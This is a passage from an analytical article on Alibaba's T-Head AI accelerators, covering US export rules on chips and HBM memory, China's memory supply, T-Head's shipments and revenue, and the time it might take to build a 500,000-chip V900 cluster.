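In January 2025 the United States also told foundries to assume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer needs a licence, unless a trusted company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This rule makes it hard for a designer to understate a chip's speed to get it made. Nvidia's H100, which is probably in the same speed class as the V900, has 80 billion transistors.

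#### Does a better design make up for an older process?

Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research argues that the gap with foreign chips will narrow only as far as China can advance both its foundries and its designs. Production volumes support this view. If T-Head has to make the V900 on the same process as the M890, much of the threefold gain in performance must come from more silicon. A chip with three times as much silicon uses three times as much of each wafer, so the foundry would deliver a third as many chips, with no more computing power in total.

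T-Head can avoid part of this through a better matrix unit or a higher clock speed, but such gains are usually less than threefold. A better manufacturing process would let it fit more circuits into the same area.

If SMIC makes the V900, T-Head also has to share SMIC's capacity with Huawei, whose Ascend chips SMIC manufactures. Wu said in August, without giving figures, that T-Head would be at least in the top two for future production capacity, apparently meaning among Chinese chip companies.

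### Where could the memory come from?

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. In December 2024 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China any HBM that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2e, the type in the 810E, moves about 460 GB/s and covers about 110 square millimetres, which is about twice the limit. The rule also covers Korean memory made with American technology.

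Chinese companies bought large stocks of HBM before the rule took effect. The 810E's memory may have come from those stocks, but Alibaba has not disclosed who supplied it.

The published capacities give a hint about the V900's memory:

- 810E: 96 GB = 6 × 16 GB
- M890: 144 GB = 6 × 24 GB
- V900: 216 GB = 6 × 36 GB

HBM2e stacks commonly hold 16 GB, HBM3 stacks up to 24 GB and HBM3E stacks up to 36 GB. All three chips may therefore have six stacks, with a newer type of memory in each generation. If so, the V900 needs HBM3E or an equivalent. Nine stacks of 24 GB would also give 216 GB, but would need a larger package.

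China's HBM production is well behind that of the leading manufacturers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of working memory, was reportedly preparing in 2025 to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix did. HBM3E is the generation after HBM3. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that it would use HBM of its own design in the Ascend 950.

The quantity of HBM is a problem too. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026. Each V900 uses six stacks, so 500,000 chips would need three million, or a year and a half of output at that rate, and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory. CXMT should make more in 2027, but memory could limit V900 production as much as silicon does. An HBM shortage might also explain why Huawei's product page lists less memory for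 the Ascend 950DT than the company had announced.

### How many chips has T-Head shipped?

In March 2026 Wu put total shipments at more than 470,000 chips. By 20 May, TrendForce reports, the total for the Zhenwu series was 560,000. If both figures were current when Alibaba gave them, T-Head shipped 90,000 chips in two months:

90,000 ÷ 2 = 45,000 a month, or about 540,000 a year.

The March total may already have been some weeks old; if so, the rate was lower. Alibaba does not seem to have published a newer total. In September, Bloomberg still reported 560,000, along with the customer count from May.

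Most of these chips must be 810Es, since T-Head unveiled the M890 on the same day it announced the 560,000 figure. Wu said in August that T-Head had made and shipped more than 500,000 chips of the previous generation.

On the March call, Wu also put T-Head's annual revenue at around 10 billion yuan, which allows a rough estimate of the average price per chip. Dividing the revenue by 540,000 chips gives about 19,000 yuan ($2,700), while dividing it by 235,000, the average yearly shipments if T-Head sold the 470,000 over two years, gives about 43,000 yuan ($6,300). T-Head also sells other products, so the true average may be lower. The V900 will presumably cost much more to make than the 810E because it has more than twice the memory.

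#### Growth and its limits

李 reports that Wu expects annual shipments to rise sharply because the product line is mature and widely used by customers. In August, Wu said that M890 supply would keep growing through the second half of the year. Alibaba has the demand, given its 20-gigawatt target for 2032.

Supply is a harder problem. Wu said in September that global shortages across the data-centre supply chain were limiting how fast Alibaba could add computing capacity. A month earlier, Alibaba had told analysts that the industry expected the shortage of AI computing to last until at least 2030. Buildings are less of a problem, because Alibaba Cloud says it can now deliver a very large AI data centre in 100 days. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit either, since Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan of its 380 billion yuan three-year investment budget by the end of June.

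These shortages also give Alibaba a reason to make its own chips even if they are slower than Nvidia's. In March, Wu said secure supply mattered more than lower cost. Alibaba also expects its profit margins to rise as T-Head's chips replace purchased ones.

Alibaba has to divide the supply between its customers and its own models. In March, outside customers were using more than 60% of the T-Head chips in its public and hybrid clouds. In November, Wu said the Qwen team was already training its next model on T-Head chips, according to 凤凰网. Those chips cannot be V900s from mass production, so Alibaba is now using older Zhenwu chips for at least some of the training it plans to do on the V900.

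### Where will the chips go?

The M890 supernode service started in Ulanqab and is due to expand to Zhongwei by the end of 2026. 李 calls it China's first cloud supernode cluster of 100,000 cards but doesn't say how many are installed. Even with all 100,000 installed, it would be a fifth of the maximum for the V900.

Alibaba has not named a site for the V900, and Wu did not say where the data centres for the 20-gigawatt target would be. A cluster of 500,000 chips would need a site with a very large power supply, or several sites linked together.

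A full cluster would use almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped by May, but it would have 108 petabytes of memory, twice as much as 560,000 810Es.

The time needed to make 500,000 V900s depends on how quickly production grows. The table assumes monthly output rises steadily from zero at the start of 2027 to a fixed level in December, then stays there. The second column assumes every V900 goes into one cluster. The third assumes outside customers take 60% of the chips and Alibaba uses the rest for its own cluster.

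| Monthly output from December 2027 | All chips go into the cluster | 40% go into the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 (the rate of spring 2026) | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 90,000 (twice that rate) | End of 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

In three of the four cases, Alibaba would not finish the cluster before the year the J900 is due, so it may never build a cluster of 500,000 V900s. Smaller clusters are much more likely in 2027.
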